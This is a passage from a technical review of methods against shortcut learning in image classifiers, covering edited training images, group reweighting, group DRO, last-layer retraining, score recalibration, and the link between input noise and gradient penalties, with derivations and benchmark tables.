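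Fewer bad edits can be tolerated when the classes are unequal in size. If every shortcut is randomized and the core feature is nearly perfect, the tolerable share of bad edits falls to the share of the rarer class, which would be about 11.5% for the malignant lesions in ISIC. The tolerance is even lower in the noiseless case if a shortcut remains unedited. In one simulation, a single bad edit among 1,000 training examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Strong weight decay raised the tolerance to as many as 30 bad edits.

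### Testing the theory on data with built-in shortcuts

The simulations use the same linear model as the theory, but with finite samples, so their results match it closely, as expected. With 100,000 examples, Alavi's rule differed from the fitted classifier on 0.39% of 7,680 group evaluations, all of them near ties. The predicted Whac-a-Mole losses appeared in 98.4% of cases, and the measured tolerance for bad edits was within 0.01 of the formula's value. When Alavi edited only half of the examples, the shortcuts remained useful in the unedited half, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. The tolerance for bad edits also dropped, from 24% to 6% in a case with three of five shortcuts randomized.

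A harder test used small photographs of cats and dogs. Alavi added a corner patch, a color tint, a colored border and a faint striped pattern, each agreeing with the label 95% of the time. The program that drew these shortcuts could redraw them at random, so the edits were exact. Alavi trained a ResNet-18 with each combination of shortcuts randomized and tested it on every combination of misleading shortcuts.

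Standard training gave 99.2% accuracy on ordinary test images and 0% on the worst group. Average worst-group accuracy was 0.1% with one shortcut randomized, 0.7% with two, 6.3% with three and 70.9% with all four. The large jump at four fits the theory, because the core feature here was weaker than any single shortcut. Randomizing all four also lowered ordinary accuracy to 73%, about what a model can reach from the animals alone. When all four were randomized in only half of the images, worst-group accuracy was 40.3%.

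The Whac-a-Mole effect was large. When Alavi randomized a helpful shortcut while a misleading one remained, the group's accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. Of the significant changes in group accuracy, 97.6% went in the predicted direction. Contrary to prediction, groups whose misleading shortcuts were all randomized lost 8.5 points on average when another shortcut was randomized, because some animals are hard to recognize and the model had needed helpful shortcuts to classify those images correctly. The tolerance formula was also only roughly right. As bad edits increased to 30%, worst-group accuracy with full coverage fell gradually from 73.3% to 54.7%, without a sharp threshold.

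Methods that use group labels did worse on this task. Group DRO, which trains against the loss of the worst group, reached 34.4%. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on balanced groups, reached 43.6%. These methods need training images from the worst groups, and there were almost none.

In a follow-up experiment, Alavi added four more shortcuts and randomized only the original four. Accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3% on groups where only the new shortcuts were misleading. A developer who removes only a known shortcut, such as a hospital tag, could therefore make the classifier more vulnerable to one that nobody has noticed.

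The results were milder on real photographs. Alavi pasted birds onto land or water backgrounds and added a watermark as a second shortcut, then fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50. Randomizing only the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on the group with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomizing both the background and the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2% and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.4 points, because the birds are easy to recognize.

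Bad edits did more damage when one shortcut remained. When 5% of the edits pasted in a bird of the wrong class, worst-group accuracy fell to 63.4% if only the background was randomized and to 96.8% if both shortcuts were. Alavi's original formula gave tolerances for bad edits of 10% and 50% in these two cases, which were much too high. Correcting for the small share of waterbirds lowered them to 3% and 21%, close to where performance broke down, but Alavi derived the correction after seeing the failure.

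### Exact and generated edits on benchmarks

The benchmark results depend heavily on the quality of the edits. Waterbirds is the set of bird composites that Sagawa and colleagues built. UrbanCars places cars in city or country scenes next to a second object. In CelebA, models classify the hair color of celebrities, and in Spawrious, they classify the breed of dogs pictured in different locations. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

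| Benchmark | Shortcut | Standard training | Exact edits | Generated edits | Best method with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds plus watermark | Background, watermark | 66.5% | 98.2% | 78.9% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.1% | 94.0% | 80.0% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | Background, second object | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | Gender | 44.8% | – | 42.8% | 89.9% |
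| Spawrious, one-to-one | Background | 55.1% | – | 73.2% | 80.1% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | Background | 34.1% | – | 46.5% | 44.1% |

Exact edits beat every method that used group labels wherever such edits were possible. They were possible only because the images had been assembled from separate layers, which let Alavi replace a background without changing the bird or car. The edits also resemble the way the benchmarks' creators made the test images. Chang and colleagues left background swaps out of their ImageNet-9 comparison because they thought this resemblance would give the method an unfair advantage. The results for exact edits are best read as what editing could achieve with an ideal editor.

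Generated edits were also at a disadvantage because the system had to work out the shortcuts from the classifier's mistakes, but this explains little of the gap. When Alavi gave the same discovery procedure access to exact edits, it scored within a point of the results in the table. The main weakness was the image editor, which often failed to change the shortcut. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background, and on the bird images with watermarks, the generated edits never changed the watermark.

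An editor that redrew the whole picture altered the core feature, the bird or car, in at least 75% of its attempts. A vision-language model was supposed to reject such edits, but 39% to 81% of the edits it accepted had an altered object. Alavi restricted changes to the area outside an automatically drawn object mask, which reduced the rate of altered objects to zero in the pilot test and to at most 0.3% in the training images.

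That protection works only if the shortcut and the core feature occupy different parts of the image. In CelebA, gender shows in the face and hair, and the editor could rarely change it without affecting the hair color or the person's identity. An automatic check removed most of these edits. In two of three runs it left no edits, so the procedure returned the original classifier. In the third run, worst-group accuracy dropped to 35%.

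## The case for reweighting groups

Generated edits failed on CelebA, but its training set already contains counterexamples to the shortcut. Of the 162,770 photographs, 1,387 show blond men, and a network that infers hair color from gender misclassifies them. Group-robust training gives more weight to such counterexamples. It doesn't alter the images, so it can't damage the core feature in them, and it needs one shortcut label per image instead of a mask.

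Shortcut labels are often easy to get. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, point out that they often come with the training images' metadata, and their method doesn't need them once the model is in use. Labels also work for shortcuts that can't be outlined in the image, such as a scanner's color cast. When the metadata don't include the labels, somebody has to produce them. Delzer and Bender tried to generate them automatically by clustering attribution maps, and got usable labels for only five of their nine dataset variants.

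### The population that the weights aim at

Importance weighting is an old statistical method for estimating a quantity in one population from a sample of another. Each example's weight is its frequency in the target population divided by its frequency in the sample. Makar and colleagues choose a target in which the label $y$ and the shortcut value $s$ are each as common as in training, but independent of each other. An example in group $(y,s)$ then gets the weight

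$$u(y,s)=\frac{P(y)\,P(s)}{P(y,s)}.$$

If $L(y,s)$ is the average loss in that group, the weighted training loss becomes

$$\sum_{y,s}P(y,s)\,u(y,s)\,L(y,s)=\sum_{y,s}P(y)\,P(s)\,L(y,s),$$

which is the ordinary loss on the balanced population. Randomizing the shortcut aims at the same population, because it gives each image a shortcut value drawn at the rate $P(s)$ regardless of the label.

Reweighting matches randomization exactly only if images with the same label have the same mix of core content with and without the shortcut. Randomization can put a patch beside any lesion, but reweighting keeps each lesion with the patch it came with. If the patched moles in ISIC are easier to diagnose, they remain so after reweighting, and the patch can still help the prediction. Makar and colleagues prove that when the mix is the same, the best predictor on the balanced population uses only the core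 content. Its expected loss stays the same however the link between label and shortcut changes.

Reweighting requires every group in the balanced population to have examples in the training set. In a balanced version of ISIC, 4.7% of the images would show malignant lesions beside patches, but ISIC has no such images to reweight. The same limit applies to all counterexamples at $\rho=1$.

### What the weights cost in data

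In a training set of 1,000 images where both labels and both shortcut values are equally common, reweighting to a balanced population gives each of the four combinations of label and shortcut value a quarter of the total weight. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction $\rho$ of the images, each agreeing image gets the weight $1/(2\rho)$ and each counterexample gets $1/(2(1-\rho))$. At $\rho=0.95$, the 950 agreeing images get 0.53 each and the 50 counterexamples get 10 each, so the counterexamples carry half of the total weight.

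The *effective sample size* measures the loss of precision. It is the number of equally weighted images that would estimate the average loss equally well, assuming that the loss varies as much in every group:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i u_i\right)^2}{\sum_i u_i^2}=4\rho(1-\rho)N.$$

| Agreement rate | Counterexamples | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 500 | 1 | 1,000 |
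| 0.90 | 100 | 5 | 360 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 10 | 190 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 50 | 40 |

The main disadvantage of reweighting the images instead of editing them is a smaller effective sample size. When $\rho$ is close to 1, the effective sample size is about four times the number of counterexamples, so collecting more ordinary images barely helps. Randomizing the shortcut in the same 1,000 images would leave all of them with equal weight.

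Makar and colleagues also see high variance as the weakness of reweighting alone. They add a term to the loss that pushes the network's internal representation to have the same distribution with and without the shortcut.

### Weights that follow the losses

Fixed weights take no account of how hard each group is to learn. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), in the version by Sagawa and colleagues, instead minimizes the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

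$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. At every step it draws a group at random and an example from that group, and makes two updates:

$$q_g\leftarrow q_g\,e^{\eta_q\ell}\ \text{(then rescale all weights to sum to 1)},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla_\theta\ell .$$

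Suppose $\eta_q$ is 0.01 and one group's loss stays 1 higher than another's. After 100 draws from each group, the ratio of the first group's weight to the second's has grown by a factor of $e\approx2.7$. The ratio stops changing once the losses are equal. The procedure adds less than 5% to training time.

Group DRO outperformed fixed weights on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" tend to accompany contradictions. Worst-group accuracy was 66.4% with standard training, 64.8% when each group was weighted by the inverse of its frequency, and 77.7% with group DRO. Inverse-frequency weighting apparently did worse than standard training because it overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others. But group DRO has no fixed target population, so its solution may differ from the one randomization is meant to produce.

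### Why a large network can make the weights irrelevant

If a network fits every training image perfectly, its loss is close to zero in every group, and so is any weighted average of those losses. Changing the group weights therefore does not distinguish one such network from another.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, start from a result about linear classifiers. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on the cross-entropy gradually approaches the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights.

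They then trained nonlinear networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relationship to the share of images classified as dogs. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal explanation. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the weights still have some influence under that theory when training stops after a finite number of steps.

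These experiments weighted classes rather than shortcut groups. For shortcuts, the most direct evidence comes from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They upweighted the small groups in CelebA and varied the size of the network. The smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit every training image had errors above 60%. The large networks classified the rare training images correctly but often misclassified new images of the same kind, which suggests that they had memorized the rare training images.

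Their explanation is that training favors solutions that require less memorization. In the example with 1,000 images and $\rho=0.95$, suppose the core feature, as far as the network can extract it, gives the wrong answer for 10% of images. A network that relies on the core feature has to memorize about 100 images, but one that relies on the shortcut has to memorize only the 50 counterexamples. Upweighting the counterexamples doesn't change how many images either network has to memorize.

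Discarding data from the larger groups until all groups are the same size makes the shortcut less accurate than the core feature. If a developer keeps only 25 images from each of four groups, the shortcut is wrong on 50 of the remaining 100 images, and the core feature is wrong on about 10. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that a large network trained on less than 5% of the data, with equal groups, performed about as well as a small network trained on all the data with reweighting.

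### Keeping the network from fitting every image

The other way to restore the effect of the weights is to stop the network from fitting everything. In their original experiments, Sagawa and colleagues did this with much stronger weight decay than usual (1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, compared with a default of 0.0001) or by ending training early. These were the worst-group accuracies on test images:

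| Training | Waterbirds, average loss | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, average loss | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularization alone made performance on the small groups worse. A network that can't fit every image has to make some mistakes, and when it is trained on the average loss, it makes them on the small groups. Group DRO specifically penalizes those mistakes.

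Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing, so Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant the developer tunes. This raised the Waterbirds result with strong weight decay from 84.6% to 90.5%. After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4%, fixed weights 88.0% and standard training 63.7%. Most of the improvement on this dataset therefore came from balancing and regularization together, and adapting the weights added a few points.

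Byrd and Lipton are uneasy about this fix. In their experiments, weight decay restored some of the importance weights' effect, and dropout, another common form of regularization, did not. But the strength of the weight decay determines how much the importance weights matter, and the theory of importance weighting gives no guidance on how strong it should be. A replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reports that weight decay restored the effect only when the training data were balanced. If that also holds for shortcut groups, the fix is least reliable when the groups are imbalanced, which is when developers most need it.

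### Refitting only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that most of the network doesn't need correcting. They trained a standard network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray. A network trained only on birds against gray backgrounds reached 95.5%. The first network had therefore learned to recognize the birds almost as well as the second, but its final layer put too much weight on the background.

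Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

1. Train the network on all the training data in the usual way, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer, and run a held-out set with equally many images from each group through the rest of the network to obtain their features.
3. Fit a new last layer to those features by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many of the coefficients to zero.

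To use more of the held-out data, they repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the coefficients. Because the groups in each subset are equal in size, the fit doesn't need importance weights, which could lose their effect. Refitting on images from the original training set worked considerably less well than refitting on held-out images.

Just Train Twice (JTT), by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), is for developers who have no shortcut labels for the training images. They train a first network briefly and collect the training images it gets wrong. Its training has to stop early because a network that fitted every image would leave this error set empty. Most rare images end up in the error set, because a briefly trained network tends to learn the shortcut first. The developers then train a second network from the start, with each image in the error set repeated $\lambda_{\text{up}}$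 times. Across four datasets, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and group DRO. It still needs shortcut labels on a small validation set for tuning.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared the methods' worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Where it needs shortcut labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Nowhere | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| JTT | Validation set | 86.7% | 81.1% |
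| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| DFR | Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% |

DFR matches group DRO with far fewer labels and by fitting only a small regression, but it can use only features that reach the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard important features before that layer. They refit the classifier on selected features from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

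### Results with few counterexamples

The Waterbirds and CelebA results come from datasets with dozens to more than a thousand images in the smallest group. In most of their tasks, Delzer and Bender gave the same methods only 800 training images, with an agreement rate of 98% in the harder version of each task. By the formula above, the effective sample size is then about 63. Each of the two minority groups had eight training images, which left DFR with a balanced set of only 32. The exception was a set of microscope images of ovarian follicles, which they left as it was, with about 1,200 training images and an agreement rate of about 82%. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four groups:

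| Task | Smallest training group | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 8 images | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% |
| Cancer in tissue from two hospitals | 8 images | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | 93 images | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% |

DFR did much better on the follicles, where it had 372 balanced images, and Delzer and Bender also attribute this to the larger set. The comparison put both methods at somewhat of a disadvantage, because DFR had to reuse images from the original training set and group DRO started from a network that had already learned the shortcut.

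Equal groups may also not always be the right target. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five integers was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest integer was odd or even. When the shortcut matched the correct answer in 50% of training examples, none of 30 two-layer networks with two attention heads learned the full rule. When it matched in 90%, 23 of 30 did.

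Chou and Hoang suggest that the network quickly fits the examples that agree with the shortcut, and the counterexamples then dominate the gradient and push the network toward the real rule. One-layer networks with a single head showed the reverse, and their success rate fell from 33% to 0%. The experiments changed the mix of examples rather than their weights, and the real rule was unusually hard to learn, so the result may not apply to reweighting on photographs.

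### Correcting the scores afterward

The newest proposal adjusts the network's scores without changing the network itself. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, studied X-rays of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. In their training data, a drain appeared in 75% of the positive images and 25% of the negative ones. If the two classes are equally common, the disease rate is 75% among images with a drain and 25% among those without.

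Standard training tends to match the scores in each group to that group's disease rate $\pi_g$. To move a score $r$ to a common rate $\pi^*$, one shifts its log-odds:

$$\log\frac{r'}{1-r'}=\log\frac{r}{1-r}-\log\frac{\pi_g}{1-\pi_g}+\log\frac{\pi^*}{1-\pi^*}.$$

With $\pi^*=0.5$, the score of an image with a drain drops from 0.60 to 0.33, while the score of an image without a drain rises from 0.40 to 0.67, so the second image now ranks as more suspicious. In the simplified classifier with score $ws+g(x)$, the shift cancels the term $ws$ if the scores are well calibrated and the core content doesn't depend on the shortcut within each class. Kina and Petersen fit a separate calibration curve for each shortcut group on validation images, giving both classes equal weight.

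They measured the result by AUROC, the probability that a random positive image gets a higher score than a random negative one. On *misaligned* images (positives without a drain and negatives with one), a standard network scored 0.23, far worse than guessing. Recalibration raised this to 0.73. On *aligned* images, which agreed with the shortcut, recalibration lowered AUROC from 0.995 to 0.73, so most of the standard network's performance on them had come from the drain. DFR reached 0.45 on misaligned images and 0.81 on aligned ones.

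This supports Kirichenko and colleagues' view that a network can rely on a shortcut and still represent the core feature. But the test set had only 100 images, and recalibration can overcorrect. With MedSigLIP, a pretrained image model left unchanged, it raised misaligned AUROC from 0.57 to 0.87 but lowered aligned AUROC from 0.89 to 0.76, so a drain now tended to lower the score.

The method also requires knowing whether each new patient's X-ray shows a drain, because that determines which curve to apply. Importance weighting, group DRO and DFR need the shortcut label only during development. A clinic that recalibrates would need a drain detector or a person to check every image, and an error in that check would shift the score in the wrong direction.

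## How adding noise to a region amounts to penalizing its gradient

When the noise is small, adding it to the patch has nearly the same effect on training as penalizing the input gradient there. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) proved this for noise on the whole input. Tikhonov regularization adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the derivatives of the fitted function. The proof changes very little if the noise is confined to a mask.

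This kind of noise is milder than randomization. It slightly changes the colors of a patch without replacing them, so the patch still predicts the diagnosis, but less reliably.

### The derivation for squared loss

Let $\varepsilon$ hold one random number per pixel. The numbers are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Each time an image comes up in training, the network receives $x+m\odot\varepsilon$ with a fresh draw of $\varepsilon$. Write $f_d$ for the derivative of the output with respect to pixel $d$, and $f_{de}$ for the second derivative with respect to pixels $d$ and $e$. For small noise, the output changes by

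$$\Delta\approx\sum_d m_d\varepsilon_d f_d+\tfrac12\sum_{d,e}m_dm_e\varepsilon_d\varepsilon_e f_{de},$$

and the squared loss becomes

$$(f+\Delta-y)^2=(f-y)^2+2(f-y)\Delta+\Delta^2 .$$

Now average over the noise. Each $\varepsilon_d$ averages to zero, so the part of $\Delta$ that is linear in the noise disappears. The product $\varepsilon_d\varepsilon_e$ averages to zero for two different pixels and to $\sigma^2$ when $d=e$. That leaves an average of $\tfrac12\sigma^2\sum_d m_df_{dd}$ for $\Delta$ and, ignoring higher powers of the noise, $\sigma^2\sum_d m_df_d^2$ for $\Delta^2$. The average loss is therefore

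$$(f-y)^2+\sigma^2\sum_d m_d f_d^2+\sigma^2(f-y)\sum_d m_d f_{dd}.$$

The middle term is a gradient penalty on the masked pixels, and the noise variance sets its strength. The last term depends on the curvature of the network's output inside the mask.

The link between noise and penalties comes from a second-order expansion of the loss. The first-order effect of the noise averages to zero, and the rest of its effect is proportional to $\sigma^2$. People often call the link first-order because the penalty contains first derivatives.

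### When the curvature term drops out

Adding noise is equivalent to a gradient penalty only to the extent that the last term is negligible. That term is zero if the output is linear in the masked pixels, since the second derivatives are then zero. It is also zero on any image that the network predicts exactly. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (Ballyk, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives approximate versions of these two conditions and notes that the second comes closer to holding as training converges.

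Bishop's own condition is weaker. The network with the lowest noisy loss predicts the average label for each input, up to an error of order $\sigma^2$. Individual labels may scatter around that average, but $f-y$ averages to order $\sigma^2$, so the whole term shrinks to order $\sigma^4$. This assumes a very flexible network and a large dataset. With only one label per image, as in most image collections, the condition comes close to requiring the network to fit its training labels.

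Earlier in training, the curvature term can matter. Suppose the network predicts 0.8 for a target of 1, and for one masked pixel the first derivative is 0.5 and the second is 1.5. With a noise variance of 0.04, the gradient penalty adds 0.010 to the loss and the curvature term subtracts 0.012. The noise lowers the loss slightly because the upward curve raises the average prediction toward the target. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*, warn that if predictions are too high or too low on average, this term may encourage strong curvature, the opposite of what the developer wants. They also give the correct size of the term, which Bishop's printed formula mistakenly halves.

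### Cross-entropy puts the pressure on different images

Skin classifiers normally train on cross-entropy. Let $z$ be the log-odds of malignancy (the logit) and $p$ the resulting probability. The loss is $\log(1+e^z)-yz$, its first derivative with respect to $z$ is $p-y$, and its second is $p(1-p)$. The same averaging gives

$$\ell+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\sum_d m_dz_d^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}(p-y)\sum_d m_dz_{dd}.$$

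The curvature term again disappears under the conditions above, leaving a penalty on the squared logit gradient with weight $p(1-p)/2$. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) note in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* that this weight depends on the prediction but not on the label.

With two classes, the original penalty of Ross and colleagues weights the squared logit gradient by $(1-2p)^2$ instead.

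| Predicted probability | Weight from noise, $p(1-p)/2$ | Weight in the Ross penalty, $(1-2p)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.96 |

Noise has its strongest effect on images the network is unsure about, which the Ross penalty ignores in favor of images the network classifies with confidence. No choice of noise variance and penalty strength makes the two match at every $p$. If a developer sets the variance so that they agree at $p=0.9$, noise has only about a fourteenth of the penalty's effect at $p=0.99$. A penalty that imitated noise would have to use the weight $p(1-p)/2$.

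This matters for ISIC, because only images with patches have a mask, and a network that has learned the shortcut classifies those images confidently. Take the simplified classifier with score $ws+g(x)$, and add Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to $s$ on the patched images. While they remain confidently benign, the loss on each is close to $e^{w+g}$. Its average over the noise is

$$e^{\,g+w+\sigma^2w^2/2},$$

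which is lowest at $w=-1/\sigma^2$. A variance of 0.25 therefore stops $w$ from falling below about −4, but a patch still divides the odds of malignancy by 55. With the Ross penalty at its usual strength of 1,000, the balance lies within 0.0005 of zero. The noise is so much weaker here because its pressure fades along with the loss as the network grows confident.

### Noise chosen to do the most damage

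Instead of drawing noise at random, a developer can search for the change inside the mask that raises the loss most, with no pixel moving by more than $\kappa$. To first order, changing pixel $d$ by $\varepsilon_d$ changes the loss by $\varepsilon_d\,\partial\ell/\partial x_d$. The worst choice moves every masked pixel by the full $\kappa$ in whichever direction raises the loss, which gives

$$\ell+\kappa\sum_d m_d\left|\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial x_d}\right|.$$

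This link is first-order, so the penalty grows with $\kappa$ rather than $\kappa^2$, and it sums absolute values rather than squares. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) prove the general version, in which the limit on the noise determines how to measure the gradient. For example, if the limit is on the Euclidean length of the whole change, the penalty is $\kappa$ times the Euclidean length of the gradient. They also consider training on the average of the clean loss and the worst-case loss, which halves the penalty.

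Worst-case noise raises the loss more than random noise of the same size because the effects of the pixels add up instead of canceling. Suppose the loss has a gradient of 0.01 on each of 100 patch pixels. Moving every pixel by 0.1 in the worst direction raises the loss by 0.1. Independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically changes the loss by only 0.01 and is equally likely to raise or lower it.

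With cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss is $p-y$ times the gradient of the logit. Small worst-case changes therefore penalize the logit's gradient with a weight of 0.01 when the network makes a correct prediction with 99% confidence, and 0.99 when it makes an equally confident mistake. Like random noise, they penalize the gradient only weakly on patched benign images that the network already classifies correctly.

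Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the link by applying changes too small to see to whole images. Their first-order predictions closely matched the damage they measured. Penalizing gradients even protected networks against attacks that search in many steps. But the networks' gradients differed greatly between training and test images, so a small gradient on the training images may not carry over to new ones, which limits both gradient penalties and added noise.

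### A linear example in which the match is exact

For a linear model with squared loss, the expansion has no higher-order terms, so adding noise of any size is exactly equivalent to adding a gradient penalty. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The shortcut $s$ always equals $y$ (perfect confounding), and the core feature is $c=y+n$, where $n$ is Gaussian with variance 1.

The model predicts $as+bc$. If the developer adds noise of variance $v$ to the shortcut during training, the average loss is

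$$(1-a-b)^2+b^2+va^2 .$$

Without noise the loss would be $(1-a-b)^2+b^2$. The model's derivative with respect to the shortcut is $a$, so the extra $va^2$ is exactly a gradient penalty of strength $v$. Setting the derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ to zero gives

$$a=\frac{1}{1+2v},\qquad b=\frac{v}{1+2v}.$$

The accuracies below are for test data with no added noise. The last column covers cases where the shortcut points to the wrong label, which never happens in training.

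| Noise variance or penalty strength | Shortcut weight | Core weight | Accuracy, shortcut right | Accuracy, shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 97.7% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| No limit | 0.00 | 0.50 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The core weight is $v$ times the shortcut weight, because least squares gives each feature a weight inversely proportional to its noise variance. Noise of variance 0.25 reduces the shortcut weight by a third but hardly helps when the shortcut misleads, because the shortcut is still more reliable than the core feature. The added noise has to exceed the core feature's own noise to be useful. At a variance of 9, its standard deviation is three times the size of the shortcut value, so it nearly replaces the shortcut. Setting the penalty's strength to 9 gives the same weights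 without distorting the inputs.

Heo and colleagues use a similar example to show a weakness of random noise. Because real shortcuts occupy many pixels, Heo and colleagues give the model $D$ copies of the shortcut, each with its own independent noise. The model can cancel most of the noise by averaging the copies, so the ratio of the shortcut's total weight to the core weight rises from $1/v$ to $D/v$. In the example above, with a variance of 9 and 100 copies, the shortcut's total weight is 0.85 and the core weight is 0.08, so the model is almost always wrong when the shortcut misleads.

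The average loss contains $v$ times the sum of the squared shortcut weights, which is also what a gradient penalty of strength $v$ adds. The penalty therefore has the same weakness at the same strength. Heo and colleagues present this weakness as a drawback of training on perturbed inputs and a reason to add a gradient penalty, but the penalty's only advantage in this example is that a developer can easily raise its strength to 900.

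The match can also be exact for a model that is nonlinear in its inputs. Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, studied a two-layer network that trains only its second layer and keeps the first fixed at random values. They found that training on many noisy copies of each example is equivalent, even when the noise is large, to training on clean data with a penalty on the second layer's squared weights and a different activation function, the nonlinear step between the layers. The result depends on a conjecture about how the network's outputs are distributed in high dimensions, and their simulations agreed with it closely.

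### Choosing the direction of the noise

Independent noise on every pixel is a poor model of how color patches vary. A real patch is more likely to be blue instead of orange all over than to have a speckled surface. Ballyk and colleagues derive the penalty for noise with any pattern of correlations. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise, which records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together, then for squared loss and a single output the penalty is

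$$\nabla f^{\top}\,\Sigma\,\nabla f .$$

Independent noise inside the mask is the special case in which $\Sigma$ has $\sigma^2$ on the diagonal for masked pixels and zero everywhere else. If the noise instead shifts all the masked pixels by the same random amount, the penalty becomes

$$\sigma^2\Big(\sum_d m_df_d\Big)^2 .$$

Suppose the output has a gradient of 0.01 on each of 100 patch pixels. Independent noise gives a penalty of $0.01\sigma^2$, and a shared shift gives $\sigma^2$, which is 100 times as large. In the linear example, sharing the noise across the copies removes the problem that Heo and colleagues describe, because averaging no longer cancels the noise. But a shared shift does not penalize a response to texture inside the patch if the positive and negative gradients sum to zero. The developer has to know how the shortcut varies before choosing the noise, whereas the standard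 gradient penalty treats every pixel separately.

Ballyk and colleagues applied the idea to recordings of brain activity from a person imagining spoken digits. Eye movements and heartbeats contaminate such recordings. They separated out these signals, rescaled them to realistic strengths and mixed them back into cleaned recordings from other trials. This raised a network's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, to 77.6%. In their theory, the gain comes from penalizing the network's sensitivity to eye and heart signals, although the extra variety in the training data may also have helped.

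In *Staying on the Manifold*, Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) keep the noisy inputs realistic. They assume real inputs lie on a curved surface, or manifold, within the larger space of possible inputs, and they add noise along that surface. This penalizes only the part of the gradient that points along the surface, so training doesn't restrict how the network responds to inputs that could never occur.

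They tested this on six surfaces in three dimensions, with at most 200 training points on each. On a rolled-up sheet called the Swiss roll, ordinary noise did not reduce the error, noise in the plane touching the surface reduced it by 38%, and noise that followed the curve reduced it by 53% to 54%. On the other five surfaces, the differences were within the margin of error. Ordinary noise does particular harm on the Swiss roll because it can move a point toward a neighboring layer, where the correct answer is different. For a patch, the corresponding method would change its color and position only in ways that real patches vary, which requires a good model of patches.

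### How closely trained networks follow the theory

Rifai and colleagues compared noise and gradient penalties directly on handwritten digits, applying both to the whole image. These are the error rates on ordinary test images, with no shortcut involved:

| Training | MNIST | MNIST in black and white | USPS postal digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.82% | 2.01% | 5.74% |
| Noise | 1.33% | 1.70% | 4.85% |
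| Gradient penalty | 1.31% | 1.65% | 4.85% |
| Noise and gradient penalty | 1.19% | 1.51% | 4.60% |

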